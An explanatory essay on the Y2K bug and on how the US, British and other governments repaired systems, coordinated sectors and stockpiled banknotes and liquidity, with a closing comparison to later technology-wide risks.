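# How governments respond to warnings of technology-wide failure, and whether they prepare too much

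## What sets a technology-wide failure apart from an ordinary one?

A technology-wide failure is the breakdown of many separate systems at about the same time because they all contain the same fault. The best-known warning of such a failure was about the year 2000 bug, or Y2K bug. Computers that stored years as two digits could misread 2000 as 1900, and during the 1990s engineers, auditors and officials warned that this might stop power stations, bank payments, air traffic control and much else on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and repairing faulty systems. The date passed with few serious disruptions, and people have disagreed ever since about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger was never that great.

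Ordinary software errors are common, and organisations cope with them. Martyn Thomas, who had run Y2K services for the consulting firm Deloitte & Touche, wrote in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) that the Y2K error was different because it could make very many systems fail at the same time.

### How the Y2K bug worked

Take a payroll program that works out an employee's age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. For someone born in 1960, a program with two-digit years calculates, in 1999:

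99 − 60 = 39

A year later the current year is 00, and the same line of code gives:

00 − 60 = −60

The right answer is 40. If the program drops the minus sign, it treats the employee as 60 and perhaps due a pension. If it accepts only positive numbers, it may stop. Or it may store the −60 and pass it to another program. The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999), described the same range of outcomes: a crash, an obviously wrong result, or bad data that nobody notices until much later, when users have to correct many accumulated errors while still looking for the source.

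The sum goes wrong whenever its two dates fall in different centuries, so some failures came early. Thomas recounts that in 1992 a 104-year-old woman in Winona, in the United States, received an invitation to join a class of four-year-olds. Her birth year was recorded as 88, and 92 − 88 is 4. Bank cards had the same problem a few years before 2000. Cards due to expire in 2000 carried the year 00, and some terminals treated them as having expired almost a century earlier.

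The usual explanation for why so many systems had the fault is the price of memory. On the IBM 7094, a large computer of the early 1960s, memory cost around $1 per byte, according to the Senate Special Committee, and a punched card held only 80 characters. Leaving out the "19" saved two characters in every date, and few programmers expected their programs to still be in use at the end of the century. Later programs could have stored four digits, but they had to exchange data with older ones that stored two, so the practice continued after the need to save space had passed. In a report reproduced in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 106-44*, the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry body that coordinated the power companies' preparations, suggested it was more likely that programmers simply wrote dates the way everybody else did. On either account, the fault was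 a shared convention rather than one supplier's mistake, so it appeared in systems that had nothing else in common.

It also reached equipment that few people thought of as computers, such as lifts, pumps and factory controllers, which contain small built-in computers called embedded systems. Factory controllers use dates to stamp their readings or to run a procedure after a set number of days, and according to Thomas their built-in software mostly stored two-digit years. Ordinary personal computers, mounted in racks, also ran a good deal of industrial machinery, and their clock chips updated only the last two digits of the year. Manufacturers mass-produced chips without knowing where they would be used, and NERC pointed out that two devices with the same name, model number and year might contain different chips, so a device's label was not much help in identifying the chip inside.

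Estimates of the number of faulty devices varied widely. John Koskinen, who chaired President Clinton's council on the problem, told a U.S. Senate (1998) hearing that a failure rate of 1 or 2 percent among the roughly 5 billion chips shipped each year could mean 100 million chips that might cause difficulty. A British government report that Thomas cites put the failure rate in compliance tests at around 5 percent for embedded systems overall and 50 to 80 percent for the more sophisticated ones. These percentages include faults that would not cause a breakdown. For example, a power station keeps producing electricity when one of its recorders prints the wrong year. Most of the problems that power companies had found by late 1998 were roughly of this kind.

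### Common-mode failures and cascades

A common-mode failure happens when many systems fail at once because they share the same fault. A cascade is a chain of failures in which one system's breakdown causes the next. People who worried about Y2K often treated the two as the same thing.

A cascade needs a link between systems. In *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis*, Lewis and Petit describe an electricity substation that supplies both homes and the local water company's pumps. If the substation fails, the taps may run dry even though nothing is wrong with the pumps. The distinguishing feature of a cascade, according to Dobson's *Analysis of Cascading Infrastructure Failures*, is that each failure weakens the system and makes further failures more likely.

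A common-mode failure needs no such link. In 2001 the engineers Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly gave the example of a power line and a fibre-optic cable that hang under the same bridge. Neither affects the other, but damage to the bridge can cut both. With the Y2K bug, the shared dependency was the calendar, so the systems at risk could be on different continents.

A defence against a cascade may be useless against a technology-wide failure. A water company can protect itself from a cascade by buying a generator for its pumps, but the generator gives little protection if its own controller has the date fault. The same applies to other backup systems. Suppose a controller has a 1 in 100 chance of failing on a given night, and a factory installs a second one as a spare. The chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000 if they fail independently, but still 1 in 100 if they fail only through a fault they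 share. Thomas quotes a 1999 warning from the International Y2K Cooperation Center, a body set up under the United Nations, that a factory's redundant controller was similar in design to the primary one, so the date would affect both.

The worst forecasts combined the two mechanisms, with the shared fault starting many cascades at once. Electricity was the main worry. Each of North America's three grids works as a single machine, and the Senate Special Committee noted that the loss of a power station in Maine could affect Florida. Nobody had comprehensively studied how many utilities would have to fail to put a whole grid at risk. Some experts thought a very small percentage might be enough if those utilities were in key places. Factories had a similar weakness because many had cut their stocks of parts and relied on just-in-time deliveries.

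### Why failing together is worse

Ten failures in one night do more harm than the same ten spread over a year. Suppose a repair crew can restore one system a day. If the failures happen one at a time, each system is out for one day, and the total loss is ten days of service. If all ten systems fail together, the first is out for one day, the second for two, and the last for ten, for a total of 55 days. For *n* simultaneous failures, the total is *n*(*n* + 1)/2 days instead of *n*. A hundred simultaneous failures would lose 5,050 days of service, compared with 100 if they happened one at a time.

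This simple model assumes that the crew cannot call for help. After a storm it usually can, because the damage is local and neighbouring companies have staff and parts to lend. A technology-wide fault may affect the neighbours too. Electric utilities rely on one another at critical moments, as NERC observed, and they also rely on the same few suppliers. By late 1998, with a year still to go, planned checks on equipment that still worked were already straining suppliers and staff. Some makers of digital control systems for power stations were struggling to meet demand, utilities were reporting a shortage of engineers and technicians, and component delivery dates were delaying some of the work.

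When failures are spaced out, people also have time to learn from the early ones. On the last day of 1996, a leap year, the control software at an aluminium plant subtracted the day's number, 366, from 366 and got zero. The software required a positive number, so it shut the plant down, damaging equipment. Operators at a sister plant in Tasmania, which ran the same software, heard about the shutdown in time to switch to manual control. This saved millions of dollars, according to the Cooperation Center's account, again in Thomas. If both plants had reached the fault at the same moment, the warning would have come too late.

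Even Y2K failures, however, would be spread over time. Programs that checked future dates, such as expiry dates, had to process dates in 2000 before the year began, while others would not process an affected record until weeks or months into it. The research firm Gartner, whose model the Senate Special Committee reported, expected problems to increase through 1999, peak sometime after 1 January 2000 and continue at a lower level for another three to five years.

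### Five features of a warning

Not every warning of this type calls for the same answer. Much depends on five features of the threat.

One difference is whether anyone knows the date in advance. In its plan for the 1998 U.S. Senate hearing, NERC described Y2K as a rare job whose "due date" could not change. A fixed date lets managers plan backwards from it and put extra staff on duty on the right night. American reactor operators could also get some advance notice, because their colleagues across the Pacific would reach midnight about 12 hours earlier.

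It also matters whether a fix exists. If one does, the remaining problem, finding the labour and time to apply it, is large but familiar. Programmers knew how to repair any given Y2K program, by storing all four digits of the year or adding a rule for working out the century. But no single repair worked for every program, and the Senate Special Committee reported over 500 programming languages in use and an estimated 36 million programs to search.

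Even when a system can be repaired, it may be impossible to test in advance whether the repair has worked. For Y2K, engineers could test systems by setting their clocks forward. When Chrysler did this at its Sterling Heights assembly plant in 1997, the security system stopped letting anyone in or out. Power companies ran similar tests on more than 40 generating units while these were producing electricity, and NERC reported that no fully repaired unit had shut down because of the bug. But North America had over 3,000 electricity organisations and over 1,400 telephone companies, and testing all their connections together was not practical.

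Failures also differ in whether an adversary is behind them. A date fault affects whatever is still unrepaired, important or not, at a predictable time. An attacker can choose the target and the moment, and can change methods when defences improve. In 1999 the Senate Special Committee feared that terrorists or criminals might use the confusion over the date fault as cover, and that foreign contractors hired to correct code might learn too much about sensitive systems. Such people might have exploited the disruption or the repair work, but nobody had created the fault to cause harm.

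The last feature is divided ownership. Y2K was a diffuse risk, meaning one spread across so many systems and owners that no single body can see all of it or remove it. The United States had about 3,200 independent electric utilities. The Department of Energy testified that it lacked the authority to force them to comply, according to the Senate Special Committee, and the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) could neither order repairs nor carry out inspections. A government can fix the faulty systems it owns, but it has to persuade, inform, pay or regulate the owners of the rest.

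### Four responses, and the trouble with judging them

Governments and companies have four main ways to respond. *Remediation* means finding and repairing or replacing faulty systems before they fail. A *contingency plan* sets out how to keep a service running, or restore it, after its systems fail. For the power grid, NERC's plans included sending staff to key sites to run equipment by hand, with backup voice links that did not share a fault with the normal ones. *Stockpiling* means holding extra supplies to last through an interruption, such as the additional diesel oil that the nuclear industry considered in 1998 for its emergency generators. Stockpiling does not suit everything. For example, nobody in the 1990s could store electricity in large quantities. *Fix on failure* means repairing a system only if it breaks.

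Most organisations combine these. NERC's president, Michehl Gent, told the 1998 U.S. Senate hearing that he was certain some Y2K problems would escape repair, and that spending without limit on every potential problem might not be prudent. Over-preparation here means spending more on a precaution than was justified by what could be known when the money was spent.

Hindsight is a poor guide to whether this happened, because successful preparation removes the visible evidence that it was needed. People call this the *preparedness paradox*. One would expect a quiet New Year's Day if the danger was grave and the repairs worked, but also if the danger was slight. Thomas recalls how quickly people adopted the second explanation once nothing seemed to have happened, with talk of a myth or a scam by greedy consultants. They may have been right, but the quiet day alone is not enough evidence to tell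 which explanation is correct.

Y2K is the main case for studying the problem because the response was so large, the feared disaster did not come, and some countries prepared far less than others. It was also unusually easy on several of the five features, since the date and the repairs were known and there was no adversary. Government stockpiles show how a precaution works when it buys time without repairing anything. Replacing the encryption that quantum computers could break is a known fix, but the date by which it must be done is unknown. The 2026 warnings of AI-enabled cyberattacks also involve an adversary, and for advanced AI more generally, it is not clear that a dependable fix or test exists.

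## How did governments get the Y2K bug repaired?

Most of the faulty equipment didn't belong to national governments, so they had to get others to repair it. British ministers accepted this in *Modernising Government in Action* (2000), the UK Government's review of the country's Y2K programme. Besides repairing its own systems, the government could raise awareness, make sure somebody dealt with each significant risk, and help maintain public confidence. The American government took much the same approach.

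### How the warning reached politicians

In 1993 the technology consultant Peter de Jager published an article titled "Doomsday 2000" in the trade magazine *Computerworld*. Slate recalled in 2009 that when he asked audiences at industry meetings who was working on the Y2K bug, rarely more than one person in ten raised a hand. Many specialists doubted that the problem was real, and the rest did not think it was urgent.

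Few managers outside the computer departments knew much about the Y2K bug. *Computer Systems and the Millennium* (1996), a briefing for members of Parliament from the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, cites a May 1995 survey of 535 British organisations. It found that 70 percent of IT managers were fully aware of the problem, but only 15 percent of senior managers were. Just 8 percent of the organisations had carried out a full audit. A large repair project needed money and staff from the whole organisation, so it could not get far while only the IT manager was worried.

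A few American agencies had started early. The Social Security Administration began work in the late 1980s, and one of its officials, Kathy Adams, led an informal committee of federal agencies that first met in November 1995. The issue reached the president through Congress. In 1996 Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan asked the Congressional Research Service to examine the likely effects. The findings alarmed him, and he wrote to President Clinton urging him to appoint an aide to direct the federal work. According to Slate, he also suggested putting the military in charge.

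Progress was slow at first. In May 1997 only 21 percent of the mission-critical systems in the 24 main federal departments and agencies could handle the new century, according to the GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000). (The GAO, then the General Accounting Office, audits the government for Congress. A mission-critical system is one that an agency needs for its core work.)

On 4 February 1998, less than two years before the deadline, President Clinton signed Executive Order 13073, which created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, chaired by John Koskinen. Koskinen was to oversee the federal agencies' work, speak for the government at home and abroad, coordinate with state, local and tribal governments, and promote suitable federal action towards private industry. The agencies' representatives on the council were senior enough to commit their agencies to a decision.

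Koskinen's council had little formal power. It set up more than 25 working groups, one for each sector, and put a federal agency in charge of each. The agency worked with the sector's trade associations, which already knew the companies and had their trust. The Department of Energy, for example, followed the power companies' progress through NERC. The council's authority was limited even within government. The Senate Special Committee complained in early 1999 that the White House budget office, rather than the council, was deciding which agencies should get emergency Y2K money, and doubted that the office was examining the requests closely enough.

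### Repairing an organisation's systems

The first job was to make an inventory. Many companies and agencies found that their lists of computer systems were inaccurate or missing. In *The Millennium Threat* (1999), Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, recommended starting from the organisation's key activities and then listing whatever each one depended on, including telephones, embedded systems, suppliers and customers. Even a medium-sized company might have 15 main systems made up of 6,000 programs and 12 million lines of code. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology estimated that a complete project for such a company could cost £15 million and occupy 50 programmers for almost three years.

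In the next stage, assessment, governments found out which systems had the fault and decided which to repair first. Britain's Ministry of Defence identified over 30,000 vulnerable systems, but only about 1,700 were critical to its work. Choosing was harder because an unimportant system might supply data to an important one.

The programmers who made the repairs often had to work without documentation, on programs that others had altered many times and in languages that few people still used. To have enough programmers, the American government let agencies rehire retired staff without the usual cut in salary or pension, and pay extra to current staff who might leave.

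Testing often took more than half the total effort. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology explained that each change to a program might affect eight other functions on average, and warned that making many changes without thorough testing could be as risky as doing nothing. The GAO's guide recommended testing in stages. After preparing a test environment, programmers would test each piece of software alone, then several pieces together, then the complete system. Finally, they would run a process from end to end, including any parts that belonged to other organisations.

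The last stage could catch errors that the earlier ones missed. In one test at the Department of Energy, a file transfer failed because one side used four-digit years and the transfer software expected two. Staff followed their contingency plan and moved the data on magnetic tape instead, then soon fixed the fault. Responsibility for such data links was often unclear, especially between federal, state and local governments.

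Every organisation also needed a contingency plan in case it had missed something or a supplier failed. The National Audit Office thought this planning was possibly more important than further repairs, given the limited resources and little time left. But only 68 percent of British government bodies had a first plan by the target date of January 1999, and only 38 percent had a plan with all the necessary parts.

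### Three ways to correct a date

The most thorough repair was to expand every year to four digits. This removed the fault permanently, but programmers had to change both the programs and the stored records, and a database might contain many millions of records. The longer dates also made the programs and records take up more space.

*Windowing* left the records alone. The programmer added a rule that assigned each two-digit year to a century, within a fixed span of 100 years. With a window from 1920 to 2019, for example, the program reads 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999, and 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019. The payroll program that had trouble with an employee born in 1960 now gets the right age in 2000:

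2000 − 1960 = 40

But on 1 January 2020 the current year is stored as 20, which the program reads as 1920:

1920 − 1960 = −40

The right answer is 60. Windowing had postponed the fault by 20 years. That was sensible if somebody was going to replace the program in that time, but programmers in the 1960s had made the same assumption about their own programs.

A sliding window, which moves forward a year every year, avoids this failure, but it still can't handle dates that are a century or more apart. In 2020, a window from 1921 to 2020 would read a birth year of 1920, stored as 20, as 2020. Two organisations might also choose different windows. If one used 1920 to 2019 and the other 1950 to 2049, a birth year stored as 35 would be 1935 in the first system and 2035 in the second. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) warned about both the end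 of the window and the mismatch between systems.

The remaining method was *replacement*, which suited old systems that an organisation wanted to get rid of anyway. Some of it would have happened without any Y2K programme. One large British retailer expected to replace all but 500 of the personal computers in its tills and stock control by 1999 in the normal course of business. But in late 1996 many new computers still failed basic Y2K tests, and most of the large software suppliers had not yet released corrected versions of their full range. A corrected version might also need a more powerful computer, in which case the customer had to buy both.

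Many organisations that were short of time took a cruder option and set their computers' clocks back. A computer set to 1972 in 2000 would show the right days of the week, because the calendar normally repeats every 28 years, but everything it produced would have the wrong year. The Senate Special Committee regarded this as a temporary measure that somebody would eventually have to fix.

### Putting pressure on the owners

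Congress could embarrass federal agencies by publicly grading their progress on repairs. Representative Stephen Horn's subcommittee issued regular report cards, and by early 1999 the government as a whole had failed all six. The Department of Energy told the GAO that the grades got senior managers' attention and motivated them. The White House budget office also sorted agencies into three tiers by progress, and in late 1998 it placed six of the 24 in the worst. By December 1999 it reported that 99.9 percent of mission-critical systems were ready. It is unclear how much the grades contributed, since the approaching deadline would have hurried the agencies anyway. The agencies also supplied the figures themselves, although the GAO and internal auditors checked some of their work.

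The Senate Special Committee could not give orders to private companies, so it held 35 hearings and wrote hundreds of letters asking organisations what they had done. It believed its letters to companies had helped move responsibility from technical staff to top management, and it considered this shift crucial to the outcome.

Companies that raised money from investors faced a legal risk if they hid how ready they were for Y2K. After Senator Robert Bennett introduced a bill on the subject, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator, reminded public companies, investment firms and issuers of municipal bonds that anti-fraud laws applied to what they disclosed about Y2K. A company had to assess its readiness before it could describe it honestly. The SEC also took action against stockbroking firms that failed to report on their readiness. In Britain,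 the campaign group Taskforce 2000 wanted a rule requiring listed companies to give full details of their readiness, according to Accountancy Age's *Y2K measures 'built on sand'*.

Auditors could put more direct pressure on companies. When they approve a company's accounts, they normally have to consider whether it can stay in business, which was in doubt if its main systems might stop in January 2000. By 1997, Thomas recalls, most audit firms had written to their clients to say that they would need certificates for all critical systems and equipment. The clients then demanded assurances from their suppliers. This spread the work to firms that no government campaign had reached, but some suppliers used the demand to sell unnecessary upgrades, and a few refused to certify equipment that they knew had never contained a clock.

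Large companies could put conditions in their contracts. Visa faced the problem well before 2000 because its cards carried expiry dates. For about five years, The Independent reported, it banned its members from issuing cards that expired after December 1999. It also threatened to fine member banks, card processors and merchants more than $160,000 a month if they did not get their systems ready.

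None of these measures helped a company that wanted to repair its equipment but could not find out what was wrong with it. The manufacturer often knew, or another customer had already tested it, but their lawyers advised caution. The threat of lawsuits encouraged companies to repair their products, but it also discouraged them from discussing those products, because a company that called a product safe could be sued if it failed. Competitors also worried that sharing test results might violate antitrust laws, which restrict cooperation between rivals.

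Congress tried to make companies more willing to share information about Y2K by passing the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act in October 1998. The Act limited the liability of companies that made statements about Y2K in good faith, and it eased some antitrust concerns. According to the GAO, the President's Council believed that this led to many more disclosures. Several large telephone companies said they would share information with smaller ones, and leading power companies held regional conferences where local distributors could learn about faulty chips, test methods and contingency plans. Australia passed a similar law, the Year 2000 Information Disclosure Act, in 1999.

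The American Y2K Act of July 1999 was meant to discourage frivolous lawsuits over Y2K failures and to encourage companies to settle problems before or instead of going to court. It came less than six months before the deadline, when many organisations had finished most of their repairs, so it probably affected what companies expected to happen afterwards more than how much code they corrected.

### Britain's programme, and the £70 million

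Britain began with a small campaign. In July 1996 the Department of Trade and Industry, the employers' federation and the software industry's trade association launched Taskforce 2000 to make private companies aware of the bug. The department gave it £70,000 for administration and £100,000 for meetings, and hoped donations would pay for the rest. Taskforce 2000 concentrated on the boards of large companies, expecting them to press their suppliers to act too. Some critics thought there was too little time left for this to work.

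The Labour government elected in 1997 created a second body, Action 2000, which started work in January 1998. It was formally a private company, because ministers wanted small firms to see it as independent of the government and the computer industry. At first it advised businesses. Then in March 1998 the Prime Minister, Tony Blair, set the goal of "no material disruption" to essential public services, and Action 2000 became responsible for checking whether the country would meet it.

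The Cabinet Office commissioned a map of what the country needed to keep running. It listed 58 main activities, such as selling food to customers, and around 1,000 detailed processes. Action 2000 brought together about 250 organisations that provided these services, and independent assessors checked each sector against common standards. Action 2000 published the results as colour ratings. Red meant a severe risk of disruption that there might not be time to correct. The best rating was blue rather than green, which might have suggested a guarantee. In April 1999 the assessors gave a red rating to 9 percent of hospitals and other health bodies in England and 9 percent of police forces in England and Wales.

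This gave ministers better information than the agencies' own reports would have, but not more power. David Clark, the minister in charge of the public sector's preparations, told Parliament in June 1998 that he lacked direct authority over health trusts and local authorities and had to persuade them (Hansard, the official record of debates, 1998). Central government also missed its own targets. It had wanted all departments and agencies to finish testing and correcting their systems by April 1999, but in March only 11 percent expected to.

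Sources differ on how much money the 1998 Budget provided for dealing with the bug. Thomas writes that it set aside £70 million to help small and medium-sized firms acquire the skills to find and repair affected systems. Blair described the money in almost the same terms in *Beat the Millennium Bug or everyone catches a cold*, a newspaper article of March 1998. But other ministers gave lower figures for the bug. Barbara Roche, a trade minister, put the amount at £26 million in a written answer in Hansard's *millennium compliance* (1998). Clark said that the Budget had provided £100 million for IT skills and that 30 percent of it would go towards the bug.

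The lower figures fit the details of the scheme. Blair promised grants of £1,300 each to train 20,000 "bug busters", which comes to £26 million. The £70 million was most likely for IT skills more generally, with at most part of it for Y2K training. It was not Action 2000's budget, which Blair separately raised from £1 million to £17 million, and it did not include the £10 million he gave to a World Bank fund for developing countries.

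The training started badly. By September 1998 the scheme had trained just 26 people, The Independent reported, and the department responsible said that many small firms had been on holiday in August. The wider campaign had better results. Blair (1999), in *1999 Speech on the Millennium Bug*, said that the share of smaller companies that had begun repairs had risen from a quarter to a half in a year, which still left half of them with no work under way and eleven months to go.

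### Countries that started late

Many governments had barely begun when Britain and the United States were well into their programmes. In a World Bank survey that Blair cited in March 1998, only 37 of 128 borrowing countries said they were aware of the problem. Some rich countries were late too. Italy had no national Y2K committee until about a year before the deadline.

In December 1998 the United Nations held a meeting for national Y2K officials, and about 120 countries sent delegates. Koskinen later said that perhaps half of them were not sure why they were there. The meeting led to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, which was set up in February 1999 under UN auspices and with World Bank money. The center was not formally part of either organisation, so it could deal with governments without waiting for a large bureaucracy's approval.

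The Center helped countries share information but made no repairs itself. It sent bulletins about every ten days to more than 400 contacts in over 170 countries and organised 45 regional conferences where officials could compare methods. According to its final report (International Y2K Cooperation Center, 2000), this saved late starters from repeating tests that others had already done. More than 170 countries sent delegates to the second UN meeting in June 1999, and nearly all had a serious national programme by then. The Center had an interest in presenting its work as a success, but the Senate Special Committee agreed that it had probably helped slow countries catch up.

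### Watching the date change

During 1999 governments focused more on what the public might do. Koskinen's council published regular assessments of each industry, ran a free telephone line and encouraged towns to hold public meetings, partly to prevent a rush for cash and household supplies. The council believed people would react sensibly if they had information they could trust.

In June 1999, Clinton ordered the creation of an Information Coordination Center for the night of the date change. About 175 to 200 people worked there, including senior officials from many agencies, who could have spoken to one another immediately in a crisis. The Center was there to find out quickly what was happening and tell Koskinen, who held regular press conferences. It did not make decisions or direct repairs.

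The Center received information from four sources, according to Willemssen (2000), who testified to Congress for the GAO in *Year 2000 Computing Challenge*. Federal agencies reported on their own services. States reported through the regional offices of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, and about 750 towns and counties used the same computer system to report. Trade bodies such as NERC reported on their industries. Information about other countries came from American embassies and from a website run for the International Y2K Cooperation Center, on which 159 countries posted their status.

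From 28 December to 7 January, each American contributor had to report twice a day, and again whenever its status changed significantly. Reports used green for normal service, yellow for reduced service and red for a serious reduction. Staff also followed up stories in the press and on the internet. For example, when a website reported a fault in a hospital's dispensing system, the Food and Drug Administration investigated and found the story was false.

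The date change fell on a Saturday, which gave organisations the weekend to correct errors before they could affect customers. Many brought in extra staff to test their systems. For the first time, emergency managers in all 50 US states were on duty at once in anticipation of a single hazard.

This arrangement was good at detecting a power cut or a telephone network failure, but much less useful for counting Y2K faults. A company that had corrected an error within an hour could still report green, and the government had no power to make private companies report every incident. Koskinen said on 3 January that some of them probably had glitches they were not reporting. Foreign reports were even less complete. On the international website, 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, recorded no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries.

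## When do governments stockpile, and what can go wrong?

Even a good repair programme misses some faults, and people still need food, water and money while somebody fixes them. Stockpiles can meet those needs, but only if normal service returns before they run out. In the earlier example, ten systems fail together and a crew restores one a day. A household with three days of supplies could manage if its system was among the first three restored. If its system came last, the supplies would run out a week before service returned.

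Stockpiling therefore makes most sense for short failures and for goods that keep. But a reserve that does no harm if households build it over several months can cause shortages if they all build it in one week.

### The same stock, bought quickly or slowly

Suppose every household normally buys seven days of food a week, and every household decides to add a reserve of three days. If they all do this in the same week, the shops have to sell ten days of food instead of seven:

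3 ÷ 7 = 43 percent more than usual

If the households spread the purchase over six months, or 26 weeks, each one buys 3 ÷ 26 = 0.115 extra days of food a week:

0.115 ÷ 7 = 1.6 percent more than usual

Now suppose the shops start the week with two days of food in stock and receive their usual seven days of deliveries, so they have nine days of food to sell. That is plenty for the slow buyers, but the rush leaves the shops a day short.

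The rush would be worse in practice, because people preparing for a power cut buy tins rather than fresh meat. Suppose a tenth of the food a household normally buys keeps well and needs no cooking. The household then buys 0.7 days' worth of such food a week. Adding three days' worth in one week raises that to 3.7, more than five times the usual amount. If households spread the same purchase over six months, weekly sales of these foods would rise by only 16 percent. Households that buy all three days' worth end up with the same reserve either way, but in a rush some households find the shelves empty.

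People may join a rush even if they don't believe the original warning. In a December 1999 poll of 515 Chicago-area residents, 40 percent planned to store bottled water, 34 percent planned to store food, and 36 percent planned to withdraw extra cash. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Poll Finds Chicago Residents Anxious About Y2K Woes* (1999), a substantial portion of those polled expected no computer problems but wanted to be prepared in case their neighbours emptied the supermarkets.

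This worry was reasonable. People can shop normally as long as they expect their neighbours to do the same. When enough of them expect the shelves to be cleared, they rush to buy first, and the shelves do empty. Bank runs work the same way, because a bank keeps only a small part of its customers' deposits as cash.

Officials knew that their own warnings could start such a rush. The International Y2K Cooperation Center listed public overreaction as a risk separate from the computer failures. It was concerned about hoarding of scarce goods such as medicines, runs on banks, and panic selling of investments in emerging economies. The fixed date helped managers plan their repairs, but it could also make a rush worse. Everybody knew when the trouble might start, so many people might wait until the last week of December to shop and go to the bank.

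### Extra banknotes for the new year

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, prepared for a possible rush for cash by printing money well in advance. In 1998 it planned to raise its inventory of notes from $150 billion to $200 billion, according to American Banker's *Fed Will Squirrel Away $50B Of Cash for Year-2000 Jitters*. Officials consulted banks and economists, looked at how much cash people had wanted during floods and blizzards, and tried to work out what would happen if depositors withdrew two weeks' worth. They expected customers to want grocery money in case the cash machines stopped working, but not to empty their savings accounts.

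That year's order was for eleven billion notes with a face value of $267 billion, including the normal replacement of worn notes. The Federal Reserve (1999) expected to have well over $200 billion in its vaults by the end of 1999, more than enough to replace all the cash circulating inside the United States, about $170 billion.

These sums overstate what the precaution cost, because printing a $100 note costs far less than $100. American Banker put the printing bill at about $458 million, $100 million more than the year before. Some of that spending was brought forward from later years. The Fed had enough large notes left over that it ordered no $50 or $100 notes for the following year, and the face value of its order fell to $67 billion. Banknotes are nearly ideal to stockpile because they are cheap to make, do not spoil and eventually go into normal use.

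The Fed also finished its build-up early, in August 1999. Edward Kelley (1999), the governor who led its Y2K project, announced this in September and said that banks were arranging to put extra cash in their own vaults. The Fed sent them about $80 billion in the last three months of 1999, up from $23 billion in the same months of 1998, according to Banker & Tradesman's *Federal Reserve Reports Just One Year 2000 Glitch* (2000). Fed officials cautioned that some of the increase might have been for Christmas shopping.

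Customers do not seem to have wanted most of the extra cash. American Banker's *Fed Recalls Extra Y2K Cash* (2000) reported that armoured trucks were queuing at the Federal Reserve banks in the first days of January to return the surplus, and that officials had seen little evidence of major withdrawals over the New Year weekend. Some banks kept the extra notes for later. The Federal Reserve wrote in its annual report for 1999 that it had met increased demands for currency at the end of the year, but also that there had been no abnormal demand for cash. Both statements can be true if the increase came mainly from banks filling their vaults.

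### Lending that hardly anybody used

Banks and investment firms could hoard money too. Early in 1999, many indicated they would cut back trading and lending in the weeks around the new year. A sound bank that relied on borrowing from others might then have been unable to make its payments, even if every computer worked.

The Fed set up a temporary lending scheme for banks, the Special Liquidity Facility, which ran from 1 October 1999 to 7 April 2000. A bank could borrow against collateral without first proving that it had tried to borrow elsewhere, which the Fed's ordinary loans required. But it had to pay 1.5 percentage points more than the Fed's target interest rate. About 70 percent of the comments the Fed received on its proposal asked for a smaller margin, according to the Yale Program on Financial Stability's *United States: Y2K Special Liquidity Facility*. Some of these commenters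 warned that banks would wait to borrow until their problems were acute. The Fed kept the margin because it wanted banks to make their own arrangements first.

Borrowing peaked at $1.2 billion on 30 December, and fewer than a dozen banks asked for these loans over the last weekend of the year. Even this small amount was more than banks needed, because on a few days large banks borrowed to profit from differences in interest rates. The Bank of Canada set up a similar scheme with a slightly smaller margin.

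In a second scheme, the Fed sold options to the securities dealers that trade directly with it. Each option gave the holder the right to borrow overnight from the Fed on certain days around the new year, at a rate set by a fixed formula. Dealers paid $6 million for $481 billion of these options, more than twice the amount officials had expected to sell, but never used them to borrow. The options covered three separate periods, so the most that dealers could have borrowed at one time was $223 billion, for the days around 1 January.

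The Fed's officials had predicted this at their August meeting, where they agreed that it would be a sign of success if dealers used very few of the options. Some evidence supports that view, although it sounds like an excuse prepared in advance. The gap between interest rate futures for December and January narrowed after an auction in October, two months before anyone knew how the date change would go. The Yale Program on Financial Stability's *United States: Y2K Standby Financing Facility* reports that many dealers told the Fed the options had eased their worries. Sundaresan and Wang later found that the scheme had helped reduce the extra price investors paid for assets that were easy to sell. The case for the banknotes is weaker, because nobody can observe how much people would have withdrawn if the Fed had not printed the notes.

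### Telling people to prepare, but not too much

At his September press conference, Kelley said that the Fed had plenty of extra cash and saw "no need for the public to hold additional cash". The first message was meant to make the second believable, since someone who is sure of getting cash in January has less reason to withdraw it in December. Deposit insurance, which then covered up to $100,000 per deposit, reassures people in much the same way.

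The plan to print $50 billion of extra notes could have backfired by making people think the central bank expected trouble. More than 100 banking and finance clients called the research firm Gartner in one week to ask whether the story was true. Most approved of the plan, according to American Banker.

Six months earlier, Kelley had told journalists in *Y2K and public confidence in the banking system* (1999) that people might become worried enough to create the problem officials were trying to prevent. He refused to guarantee that nothing would go wrong. He asked reporters to challenge unproved claims by experts and to avoid treating isolated faults as a general breakdown, but also to offer practical advice and report problems fully. The Senate Special Committee's advice to households, which Gallup quoted, was similarly balanced. It said Americans should prepare on the basis of "facts and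 reasonable predictions" about vital services, which was sensible but gave families little help in deciding how much food to buy.

Governments had another reason to be careful about how much help they promised. *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell, 1999), a report for the US Department of Commerce, discussed the danger of moral hazard, which arises when protection against a loss makes people less careful to avoid it. A company that expected the government to rescue it might have spent less on repairs. The government responded by insisting that every owner remained responsible for its own systems.

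### What Americans stored in 1999

The polling firm Gallup asked Americans several times which precautions they would take. Their plans for food and for money moved in opposite directions:

| Planned precaution | December 1998 | August 1999 | December 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile food and water | 26% | 36% | 42% |
| Withdraw a large amount of cash | 31% | 25% | 21% |
| Withdraw all money from the bank | 16% | 10% | 6% |
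| Buy a generator or wood stove | 17% | 14% | 12% |

Planned withdrawals fell, as one would expect if the reassurance about banks was working. General good news about repairs may also have caused the fall, although people who thought the danger was fading would probably not have become keener to store food. Storing a few tins was mostly harmless, and perhaps they saw it that way.

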